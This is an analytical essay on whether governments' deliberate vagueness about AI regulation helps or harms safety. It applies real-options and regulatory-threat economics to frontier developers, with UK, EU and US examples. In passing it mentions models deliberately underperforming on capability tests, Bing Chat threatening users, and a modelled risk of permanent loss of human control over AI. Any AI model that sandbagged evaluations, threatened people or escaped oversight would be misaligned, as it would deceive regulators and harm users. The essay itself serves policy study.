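# Does deliberate vagueness in national AI policy help or harm safety?

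## What counts as deliberate vagueness, and as a safety outcome

National AI policy is the laws, guidance and public statements through which a government tells companies how they may build and sell artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments have taken very different approaches to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union, South Korea and some US states passed laws while the technology was still changing fast. India, the United Kingdom and the US federal government left companies unsure for long stretches whether binding rules would come and what they would require. People who favour waiting argue that it lets a government learn before it commits, and that the possibility of a law is enough to make companies behave well. Critics think companies put off safety work that isn't required, and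 eventually stop believing that rules will come.

AI policy texts range from vague to specific. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Ten weeks earlier, the European Commission had gained the power under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, include failing to hand over documents that the Commission requests. A developer's lawyer can work out from Article 101 what a breach might cost, but can learn from Narayan's sentence only that a law is possible.

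### Four things a government can leave unclear

Deliberate vagueness is a government's choice to leave unclear whether, when or how it will regulate, even though it could say more. It is one source of policy uncertainty, which is firms' inability to predict future rules or their enforcement, whatever the cause. The opposite is early commitment, in which a government adopts binding rules, or specifically promises to adopt them by a set date, while the technology and its harms are still changing.

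Most governments are clear about some parts of their plans and vague about others. They can be vague even about the most basic question, whether there will be rules at all. When MPs asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026 whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to win agreement on them in the G20, the group of large economies that the UK will chair in 2027. A company cannot tell from that answer whether Britain would pass a law if the G20 failed to agree.

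Even when rules are certain to come, their requirements can remain unspecified. One of the principles Burnham set out that day is independent verification, under which outside experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", could check how developers manage risk, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The principle leaves open who the experts would be, which tests they would run and what findings would delay a release. The EU has a milder form of the same gap. A company that follows an official "harmonised" technical standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act. But by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission instead points companies to a Code of Practice, which carries no such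 presumption.

A policy can lack dates, as in Britain, or its dates can change. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package that postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, the last of which now apply from 2 August 2028. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presented the changes as simplification that would help companies comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, found them "more cosmetic than real" and thought that the EU had mainly given itself more time. A firm that has seen one deadline postponed may well doubt the next, so postponement can reduce a government's credibility, meaning the probability that firms assign to it doing what it says.

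A law can also be clear but poorly enforced, and Narayan's own speech contains a good example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The factory inspectorate that followed in 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Mill owners knew what the law required and when it took effect, but they could still reasonably bet that nobody would check.

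These differences affect how developers behave. A developer that is sure a testing law is coming can hire evaluators even before it knows what form the law will take, while one that has read a detailed draft but has no idea whether it will pass may prefer to wait.

### Deadlock, indecision, refusal and discretion

Companies can be unable to predict the rules even when no government intends the uncertainty. This can happen in a deadlock, when politicians want different laws and no side can pass its own. For example, the US Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, then in 2025 considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

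Indecision is a failure to agree inside the government. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described British ministers in October 2026 as "struggling to agree" on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers could not have stated a clearer policy because they had not yet settled on one. Careless statements can add to the uncertainty. Narayan, a minister, had just told a conference audience that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer, replied that Narayan was overstating the law, which lets copyright owners sue a developer who trains on unlicensed material but does not ban training.

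A refusal, by contrast, is clear, and firms can plan around it. On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said in the same interview, which Corbett (2026) also covered in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to vanish. Six days earlier the prime minister had named independent verification as a principle, and eight weeks earlier the AI minister had promised laws wherever necessary. Each position is fairly clear on its own, but together they give a company little help in predicting the government's next move.

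Flexible rules are a separate category, in which a legislature fixes the purpose of a law, names the regulator and limits its powers, but lets the regulator revise the technical detail as models change. An amendment that the UK government proposed in October 2026 to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is close to the border between flexible and vague. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the same clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. A rule can reasonably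 be called flexible rather than vague if a company can tell who will decide, on what grounds and by when. Under this amendment the government will decide, but much of the rest is left to secondary legislation.

### How to tell whether vagueness is deliberate

Evidence of intent can come from the reasons ministers give, repeated deferral of a promised decision, or a draft that officials wrote but withheld.

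Stated reasons are the easiest to find and the easiest to misread. Reynolds worried that Britain could lose access to the frontier models if it legislated. Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, adds that officials fear that if Britain created a new regulator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models but does not regulate them, could lose its early access to American systems. These are reasons not to legislate, but they don't justify being unclear about whether to legislate, because a minister with the same fears could announce that there will be no testing law before 2030.

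Delaying legislation is weaker evidence of deliberate vagueness than it looks. Kraus wrote in August 2025 that the UK "continued delaying" its AI legislation, and in December 2026 Business Quarter still found no timetable for a dedicated law. But the prime minister had changed in between, so the two governments may have delayed for different reasons. Outsiders also can't tell whether a government is delaying strategically or is just stuck. A withheld draft is better evidence because it shows that the government could have said more. But outsiders seldom learn of one, and officials sometimes withhold a draft because it is bad.

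Even a lot of such evidence rarely settles whether vagueness was deliberate, because ministers whose different aims kept them from agreeing have an incentive to describe the result afterwards as a strategy. A sensible standard is to call vagueness deliberate only where someone in authority has given a reason for keeping options open, and either a pattern of deferral or a withheld draft supports it. By that standard, the UK's silence about timing looks deliberate, since Burnham has openly put an international agreement first, but its silence about content looks more like indecision. Developers face the same uncertainty either way, but the distinction matters for judging governments, because a government can stop being vague if it chose to be, but not if it is deadlocked.

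### The effects to judge, and the trouble with measuring safety

A policy of vagueness could change what developers do about safety, where and when companies invest, and whether companies believe the government's later commitments. The effect on investment matters most for irreversible investment, which is spending that a company cannot recover if conditions turn out badly, such as much of the cost of a data centre. The effect on whether companies believe the government is the hardest to observe. The best sign of it is probably whether companies start preparing well before a deadline or wait to see if the deadline holds.

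Safety also needs to be split into inputs and results. Inputs are what people do to try to make AI safer. They include pre-deployment testing (the examination of a model before its release, usually by a government body), hiring specialists and giving outside evaluators access. They also include frontier safety policies, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of these are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. Results are the incidents that happen and the harms that people avoid.

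Inputs are easy to count. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. The vulnerability count is closer to a safety outcome than the other measures, but nobody knows how many of those vulnerabilities an attacker would have found and used.

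Few measures of safety outcomes exist, and those few are hard to interpret. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The figure is alarming, but it isn't a test of British policy towards developers. It counts reports, which may rise because victims have learned to recognise AI's part in an attack, and the models themselves had improved over the same months.

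The scarcity has several causes. Nobody can observe a harm that was avoided, and the worst harms that people fear from AI are rare or have not happened. Nobody in Britain has to report most of what does go wrong. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's framework. Developers also hold much of the best evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted a lot of what an outside evaluator published about the company.

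So nearly all the available evidence concerns inputs, and some inputs deserve more weight than others. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools beat AISI's most difficult hacking test in only five hours. Such a finding makes people safer only if someone acts on it, and the committee notes that the UK has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. A test that made a developer change or postpone a release therefore counts for more than a published policy, which counts for more than a promise to write one.

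### Where six governments stand

The table places six governments on the four dimensions. The date beside each name shows how recent the entry is. The entries for India and the US federal government follow *The New Rules of AI* (2025), a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

| Government | Will there be rules? | What will they require? | When will they apply? | How will the state enforce them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
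| India (December 2025) | Unclear: no specific AI law, though the government is considering some | Guidelines only | No date | No penalties specific to AI |
| United Kingdom (December 2026) | Unclear: no frontier AI law; one minister rejects a testing duty while the government seeks powers through a cyber bill | Four broad principles; detail of the cyber powers to follow | No timetable for an AI bill | AISI tests by agreement and is not a regulator |
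| US federal government (December 2025) | Partly clear: the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Unsettled | No date | Agencies apply older laws, for example against deceptive practices |
| European Union (October 2026) | Clear | Partly clear: duties exist, most technical standards do not | Clear on paper, after a postponement: full effect on 2 August 2028 | Clear: power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026 |
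| South Korea (January 2026) | Clear: a general AI law | Partly clear: decrees and guidelines supply the detail | Clear: since 22 January 2026 | Small fines, after a grace period of at least a year |
| California (January 2026) | Clear, short of federal preemption (a federal rule that overrides state law) | Mostly clear: published safety frameworks and incident reports | Clear: since 1 January 2026 | Clear: civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

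South Korea sets firm dates but is lenient on penalties, while the EU has large penalties but unfinished standards. Calling either policy simply "clear" would leave out the part likely to worry a developer.

### Few countries, and fewer with frontier developers

Comparing these rows can suggest a cause but can hardly prove one. Six governments are a tiny sample, and most of the companies that build the strongest models are based in the United States and China, which the MPs' committee points out puts them outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. A British or Indian policy, vague or firm, has to influence foreign companies that also follow policy in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels. If an American developer tests its next model more thoroughly, the reason could be policy in any of these places. Governments also tend to change course together. Kraus attributes the turn away from safety in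 many democracies to the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. Any of these could lead a government to shelve a law and a developer to trim its safety work, without either decision causing the other. Developers can also influence policy. Reynolds opposes a testing law partly because the developers are abroad and might withhold their models. And because models keep improving, differences between the years before and after a policy change can reflect the technology as well as the policy.

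Comparisons within the same set of companies avoid some of this. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, relative to the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of new models in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction for the British delays, but the UK had no frontier AI law that could have caused them. If the obstacles in the UK also exist in the EU, the AI Act can account for only part of the EU's figure.

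## Models of waiting: firms that delay investment and governments that delay rules

Economists use real options theory to analyze when a company should invest if it does not yet know which rules it will face. They treat the chance to invest as an option that the company can use now or keep for later. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to pass a law now or wait until it knows more.

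### Why a company may put off a profitable project

Business investment often falls and recovers much faster than companies' long-run prospects change. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) explains this by assuming that companies cannot undo their investments and that news about what those investments will earn keeps arriving. A company then has to compare investing today with waiting for more news, even if the project makes money on average. In the 1980 working paper behind the article, Bernanke wrote that the company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will soon show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

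Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will be worth 180 if the government chooses light AI rules, or 60 if it chooses strict ones. The odds are even, and the government will decide within a year. The centre is worth 120 on average, so building now brings an expected profit of 20. A company that waits will build only under light rules, which gives it an even chance of making 80. With interest at 10 per cent, 80 in a year's time is worth about 73 today, so the expected profit from waiting is about 36. The company therefore does better to wait, and the difference of about 16 is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until it knows more. Waiting avoids an even chance of losing 40, which is worth 20, but delays the profit under light rules, which costs the company nearly 4.

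The bad outcome affects the company's decision far more here than the good one. The company would build at once if the value under strict rules rose from 60 to 93, but the value under light rules would have to rise from 180 to 540 to have the same effect. Bernanke showed that this asymmetry is general and holds even for investors who enjoy risk. A government that wants companies to build soon can therefore do more by ruling out the harshest rules than by hinting at generous ones.

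The example also assumes that the company will know the rules in a year. If it won't, waiting gains it nothing, because it would face the same gamble a year later, when an expected profit of 20 is worth only 18 in today's money. Bernanke therefore argued that uncertainty affects the timing of investment only if the uncertainty is likely to shrink soon. A government that promises a decision next spring gives companies a stronger reason to wait than one that, like Britain's, gives no date.

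Uncertainty that investors don't expect to end still deters investment, because it lowers their expected return. *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989) models economic reforms that investors think might not last. Investors move capital into the sector that a reform favours only if the extra return covers the cost of moving and the expected loss from a reversal. That expected loss is the yearly probability of reversal multiplied by the costs of entry and exit, which investors cannot recover. If those costs come to three-quarters of the capital, a 10 per cent chance of reversal each year deters investment as much as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the yearly return. Rodrik chose the three-quarters figure as plausible and did not measure it. At the same figure, a reform that raises returns by 10 points discourages investment on balance if investors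 put the yearly chance of reversal above 13.3 per cent. A government that keeps its AI rules light but won't say whether they will stay light could deter investment in the same way.

### When rivals will not wait

Now suppose the company has rivals, and a year's delay would let them take enough business to cut the value of its data centre under light rules to 130. Waiting is then worth half of 30, discounted by a year, or about 14. Building now is still worth 20, so the company builds now. It would do the same whenever delay cut the value under light rules by more than a fifth. The investment is no safer than before, since the company still has an even chance of losing 40. But the cost of delay in Bernanke's rule is now greater than the gain from learning the rules.

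If two such companies could agree to wait, each would expect to make 36 instead of 20. But neither wants to be the only one waiting, and each may build only because it expects the other to. If a head start raised the value under light rules above about 213, a company would build even if it were certain its rival would wait.

The accounts of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fit this picture. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, took figures from the registration statement that Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public. In the second quarter of 2026 the company spent $5.56 billion on compute (processing power) and infrastructure, four times as much as in the same quarter of 2025, although the US government had not settled on federal rules for frontier developers. Anthropic also wrote that demand for compute had historically exceeded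 its capacity, so delaying would probably have reduced its sales. Alternatively, it may have thought strict rules unlikely, in which case it had little reason to wait even without rivals.

Data centres may also be easier to reuse than the example implies. Leicht notes in *A Moving Target*, a commentary on US AI policy, that the best chips suit most AI applications and that their owners can rent them out in parts. If rent from other users kept a centre's value above 93 under strict rules, its owner would have no reason to wait. Anthropic, however, warns in its filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

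A race affects the timing of companies' construction more than its location. A developer in a hurry can still avoid a country whose rules it cannot predict if another country has enough electricity and land.

### Safety spending under the same logic

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the first detailed account of the theory, Dixit and Pindyck asked when companies should hire people and develop products, as well as when they should buy equipment. The same question applies to hiring evaluators and developing safety tests.

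A testing programme might cost a developer 10. If the government makes tests compulsory, the programme saves the developer 30 by letting it release its models on time. Otherwise, it is worth nothing. If the law has an even chance of passing, starting now yields 5 on average, while waiting a year and starting only if the law passes yields about 9. The developer therefore waits. Competition gives it little reason to hurry, because rivals win few customers by preparing for a law that may never pass. If the programme also brings in at least 7.5 with or without a law, the developer starts at once. A vague policy in a fast-moving industry can therefore delay safety work that only a law would make worthwhile, without reducing spending on more capable models.

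Security is the safety spending most likely to pay off whatever rules a government adopts. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run it, are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. But stopping a foreign intelligence service costs much more than stopping ordinary thieves. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, cites former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that developers have little realistic chance of protecting their weights against a sustained Chinese effort to steal them. Much of the harm from such a theft would fall on people outside the company, so the company's private incentive to prevent it is too weak.

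Safety researchers are useful to a developer even if no law passes, because they can move to other work and some of their discoveries also make models more capable. According to Gan, Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, though it based the figure on best-effort labels for a single week. Staff who specialise in complying with one country's proposed law are a riskier hire, because much of their expertise loses its value if the law doesn't pass.

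Evaluations are harder to classify. A developer has its own reasons to find out before release whether a model is dangerous, including the fear of lawsuits, although Winter and Bullock doubt that existing liability law is strong enough. But it also has a reason not to record what it finds. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice that warns companies against documenting hazards, because an opposing lawyer can show the documents to a jury. Without a rule that requires such records, an honest report can do the company that writes it more harm than good. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Uncertainty about the law can prevent this kind of work, not just delay it, because a developer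 that expects no law has a reason never to start.

Preparation time also matters. If building a testing team takes a year and a law could take effect in three months, a developer that waits risks having to hold back a model. A long grace period removes that risk, so the developer loses little by waiting. Developers may also spend on safety to head off a law. This is a separate incentive, and it depends on how they interpret the government's threats.

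### The government's own option to wait

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying public decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a government deciding whether to allow an irreversible development. Suppose that building on a wild valley brings 10 in the first decade, and afterwards either a gain of 100 or a loss of 60, with even odds. A planner who works with averages counts the later effect as a gain of 20, so building now looks worth 30 and building later 20, and the planner builds now. But if research during the first decade reveals which outcome would follow, a planner who waits will build only in the good case, and waiting is worth 50.

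The planner mistakenly valued waiting at 20 instead of 50. Arrow and Fisher called the missing 30 quasi-option value, the value of the information that a government can use because it has delayed. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that waiting is still not always right. If the first decade's benefit were above 30, the planner should build at once despite the uncertainty.

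In the original argument, waiting meant holding back the developers of a building project. People who want to delay AI rules apply the same logic to laws, arguing that the government should not commit itself until it knows more. Whether they are right depends on which is harder to undo, the law or the harm it would have prevented. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that policy costs and lost benefits can both be irreversible. Winter and Bullock argue that regulations tend to persist, and note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it could not quickly repair a bad one. Some harms are also irreversible, since no government can recall stolen model weights.

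The philosopher David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology's course while the technology is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology and change has become expensive. In this dilemma of control, unlike in Arrow and Fisher's problem, acting becomes more expensive as knowledge improves. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct over attempts to forecast.

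### Radical Optionality: preparing to regulate without regulating much

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should keep their options open by avoiding heavy rules for now and spending an "almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on becoming able to regulate well. They assume that AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody can predict its capabilities or the best response, that such a technology will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the institutions to provide it takes years.

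Winter and Bullock's programme does include laws that would require developers to publish some information about their safety practices and report more sensitive details to the government. Audits and whistleblower protection would follow. Winter and Bullock think these duties would be a small burden on companies. A US reporting rule that officials proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want much more money for official testing. They think even AISI is far too small, though it has roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

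They want regulators, not legislatures, to set definitions that are likely to become outdated. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold, but under the bill California would have had to pass another law to do so.

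This programme is very different from a vague policy, because a government can follow all of it while stating publicly what it already requires, who is preparing further rules and what evidence would bring them into force. If a government instead stays silent and builds nothing, it will eventually face the same decision with no more expertise than it has now.

The programme's main weakness is that it does not say when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock want governments to act once it "becomes clear" that regulation is necessary. Leicht, who also thinks it too early for comprehensive rules, doubts that anyone will know in time. Effects on jobs and visible harms appear late, and a new training method can raise capabilities before then. A legislature could pass a law that takes effect when models reach a set level of capability. But Leicht expects a loosely worded trigger to create uncertainty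 of its own, and a precise one to tempt developers to make their models underperform on the test. Voters would also give politicians little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

### How much evidence should a government demand?

A year before *Radical Optionality*, Casper and colleagues criticized a different argument for waiting, that governments should have strong evidence of harm before passing any highly committal law. Politicians and researchers were making this argument, including Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues replied that companies control much of the evidence and disclose it selectively, and that researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions, which helped engineers to discount warnings before it exploded in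 1986.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. The paper accepts that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 such measures. By its count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the UK had adopted one, its testing institute.

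Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. That is a good reason to check who is asking for evidence, but it doesn't show that every such request is a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the feared harm turned out to be real. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably kept out a clean source of energy and so led to more deaths from air pollution.

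The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want reporting duties, outside assessments and whistleblower protection soon, and both would accept a delay for heavier rules. They differ more over thresholds. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply above a set training cost or amount of compute, arguing that a mistake would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. But this argument considers only companies that a threshold covers by accident. DeepSeek's model illustrates the opposite mistake, in which a powerful system falls below the threshold and the government never hears about it.

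### When waiting buys knowledge

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish facts that emerge through time or research whether or not anyone builds, such as the medicinal uses of wild plants, from facts that emerge only through development. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field holds enough oil. Arrow and Fisher's case for delay applies to facts that will emerge anyway. If only action can reveal a fact, the case for some early action becomes stronger, and a small step may be enough to reveal it.

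A government that delays AI rules can learn some things with little effort, such as what newer models can do and whether European fines change how developers behave. But it won't learn about near misses inside companies that have no duty to report them, or what a testing duty costs in practice. A narrow reporting law is like an exploratory well, because it commits the government to little and produces facts that waiting would not. Waiting without such a law mostly loses time and may make companies less likely to believe the next promise of rules.

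Waiting for more knowledge is also worthwhile only if that knowledge could change the decision. Gan tested this with a model in which a regulator tells a single developer how to divide its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Without intervention, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must choose fixed shares before learning which of 13 accounts of how safety research works is true. In the ten accounts where safety research does not make models more capable, the fixed rule left the risk of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best rule a fully informed regulator could have picked from the same options.

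In Gan's model, acting reduced the risk far more than having better information did. In the main case, raising the share of compute used for safety from 5 to about 15 per cent, at customers' expense, cut the risk from 75 to 58 per cent. Starting with more than a third and then tapering cut it to 51 per cent, because early discoveries protect against nearly all the later danger. A regulator that waited for better information would miss the period when safety research does the most good.

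The exception is safety research that also speeds up capability research. A regulator that doesn't know whether this effect exists could lose about 6 percentage points in one central case, and between 7 and 11 when Gan varied other assumptions. Finding out would remove the 6-point loss, but learning whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it.

These numbers depend on assumed risks and describe one developer whose rivals do not respond. One of Gan's fixed rules was close to the best available but still left the risk above 99 per cent where the danger continues after AI reaches its most advanced stage. The model concerns shares of compute, so it gives little guidance on when to pass a testing or licensing law. It does suggest that a government should first try to learn how far safety work advances capability, but developers may not have the answer ready. Anthropic plans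 its compute as a single pool and does not assess it workload by workload, so a regulator would probably have to require new records to find out.

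## Models of regulatory threats and unclear legal standards

The strongest theoretical argument for vagueness relies on a regulatory threat, a signal that binding rules may follow if firms do not act on their own. A developer that cannot influence whether a testing law passes often does best to wait for the outcome. If lawmakers will drop the law once companies behave well enough, however, early safety work can be worth the expense. Economists developed this argument in the 1990s for pollution, where governments were signing voluntary agreements with industry.

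### How much a firm will pay to avoid a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator negotiating with a polluting firm under the threat of legislation. The firm will accept voluntary measures that cost up to the probability of a mandate multiplied by the mandate's cost. If a law has a 30 per cent chance of passing and would cost a developer $100 million, the developer will spend up to $30 million on measures that are certain to prevent it.

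That money can buy a lot of safety, because the first precautions are usually the cheapest. If costs rise with the square of the safety level, so that ten units cost $100 million and five cost $25 million, then $30 million buys about 5.5 units. Pushing for a law that requires ten units would yield only three on average, because the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing. A government that doubts it can pass its bill may therefore get more safety by threatening to legislate than by trying to.

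How much safety the regulator gets depends on bargaining power. It gets 5.5 units only if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the firm could make such an offer instead, it would offer three units, which would cost it $9 million and give the regulator no more safety than it could expect from trying to pass the law. An earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that a higher probability of legislation generally leads to more abatement, and that a high enough probability can produce the socially ideal amount but does not guarantee it.

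A government that could pass the law at will gives up ten units to get 5.5 if it only threatens to pass it. A threat still makes sense if the last 4.5 units are not worth the extra $70 million, or if the law might lock in a mistake. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a theoretical paper on clean technology, argues that it is sometimes best for a government to regulate with some probability rather than with certainty, and that such a threat is credible because the government would still want to follow the same policy later.

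But this assumes that the firm's conduct affects the probability of a law. If voluntary measures only cut the probability from 30 to 20 per cent, they are worth $10 million to the developer. If the developer has no idea what would satisfy lawmakers, it may decide that nothing would and spend nothing. For a threat to be effective, lawmakers have to make clear which conduct would avert the law, even if the law itself remains uncertain. Few vague AI policies specify this. When Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, he gave developers no test they could pass to avoid legislation. Repeated delay may weaken a threat further by making firms think a law is less likely.

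### When a likelier law produces less voluntary action

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who must spend money and effort organising before they can win a law. Firms can regulate themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The paper also found that companies in the United States reduced releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership of conservation groups.

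Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, added uncertainty about whether the campaigners' law would pass. In their model, an industry first decides how much to do voluntarily, and a campaign group then decides whether to fight for a law. The group fights if the probability of winning, multiplied by the extra safety the law would bring, exceeds the cost of campaigning.

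Suppose again that a law would require ten units of safety at a cost of $100 million, and that a campaign costs the group as much as one unit is worth to it. Their model then gives these results:

| Chance that the law passes | Voluntary safety needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that safety | Expected cost of the law if the industry does nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
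| 15% | 3.3 units | $11 million | $15 million | Acts voluntarily |
| 30% | 6.7 units | $44 million | $30 million | Nothing |
| 80% | 8.75 units | $77 million | $80 million | Acts voluntarily |

At a probability of 30 per cent, the industry does nothing, because a half-measure would cost money without stopping the campaign. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the same probability produced up to 5.5 units because the regulator could commit to accepting them. A developer's willingness to act can therefore depend on whether anyone can promise that good behaviour will be enough. It is hard to see who could make that promise in AI policy. A minister can't bind a future parliament, and an American president can't stop Congress or California from passing a law.

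Firms may also not know how much a campaign would cost its organisers. Lyon and Maxwell found that greater uncertainty about this can raise or lower voluntary action. If the possible costs are close together, the industry may do enough to satisfy even the most determined group, as a form of insurance. If they are far apart, doing so becomes too expensive. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that such insurance may explain why some US companies promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. They didn't test this explanation against others, such as a wish to influence later rules.

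The uncertainty here is about campaigners and votes, so a government does not have to create it. Campaigning can also become easier without a change in policy. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark saw signs that regulation might soon be possible in the United States, because evidence that chatbots can harm children had alarmed politicians in both parties.

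Guy Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2008) argued that threats of this kind control a great deal of behaviour, in banks and professions as well as factories, even when no law follows. Halfteck, a legal scholar, also saw a constitutional problem, because a legislator who extracts a concession by threatening a bill does not need a majority to pass it or a president to sign it, and no court reviews the result. A minister who is deliberately vague with AI developers may gain similar power, with no written rule for Parliament to amend.

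### Free riders, rivals and measures for show

A threat against a whole industry is weaker than one against a single firm, because each company would like the others to pay. Suppose five developers each face an expected cost of $30 million from a law that the government will drop if together they spend $80 million on safety. Sharing equally would cost each of them $16 million. But one developer can refuse to pay and still avoid the law, because the other four gain even if they pay $20 million each. A second can do the same, because the remaining three still gain by paying about $27 million each. If a third refused, the last two would have to pay $40 million each and would prefer to risk the law, so three developers pay and two free ride.

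Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when an industry tries to meet a joint emissions target under the threat of a tax, some firms have an incentive to take part despite free riding. Segerson and Miceli, however, concluded that free riding can make any agreement less likely. Having few frontier developers should help, because each can see that the deal might collapse without it. But a deal in London or Washington can't bind a Chinese developer that also sells worldwide, and the companies in the deal may resent subsidising it.

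Neither model includes a race between developers, in which voluntary measures cost much more than the same measures required by law. Suppose that extra testing costs a developer $20 million, and that rivals take another $40 million of its business if it alone delays its release. Testing voluntarily then costs it $60 million. If a law makes everyone test, the developer doesn't lose that business, and its cost is only $20 million. Avoiding a 30 per cent chance of that law is therefore worth $6 million to the developer, a tenth of what voluntary testing would cost. A developer in this position may sincerely want a law that requires everyone to test and still refuse to test alone.

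Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes several such pressures on frontier developers. They compete for market share as if their survival depended on it, and rivals can benefit from safety research they did not pay for. They also share a reputation, so an AI accident comparable to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt careful companies as well as careless ones. Each developer therefore has reason to want its rivals to be careful but too little incentive to be careful itself. Caution may win some customers. Axios reported that Anthropic's app reached the top of Apple's download charts days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But a few days of downloads are weak evidence that caution attracts customers, and many people may have been reacting to the news.

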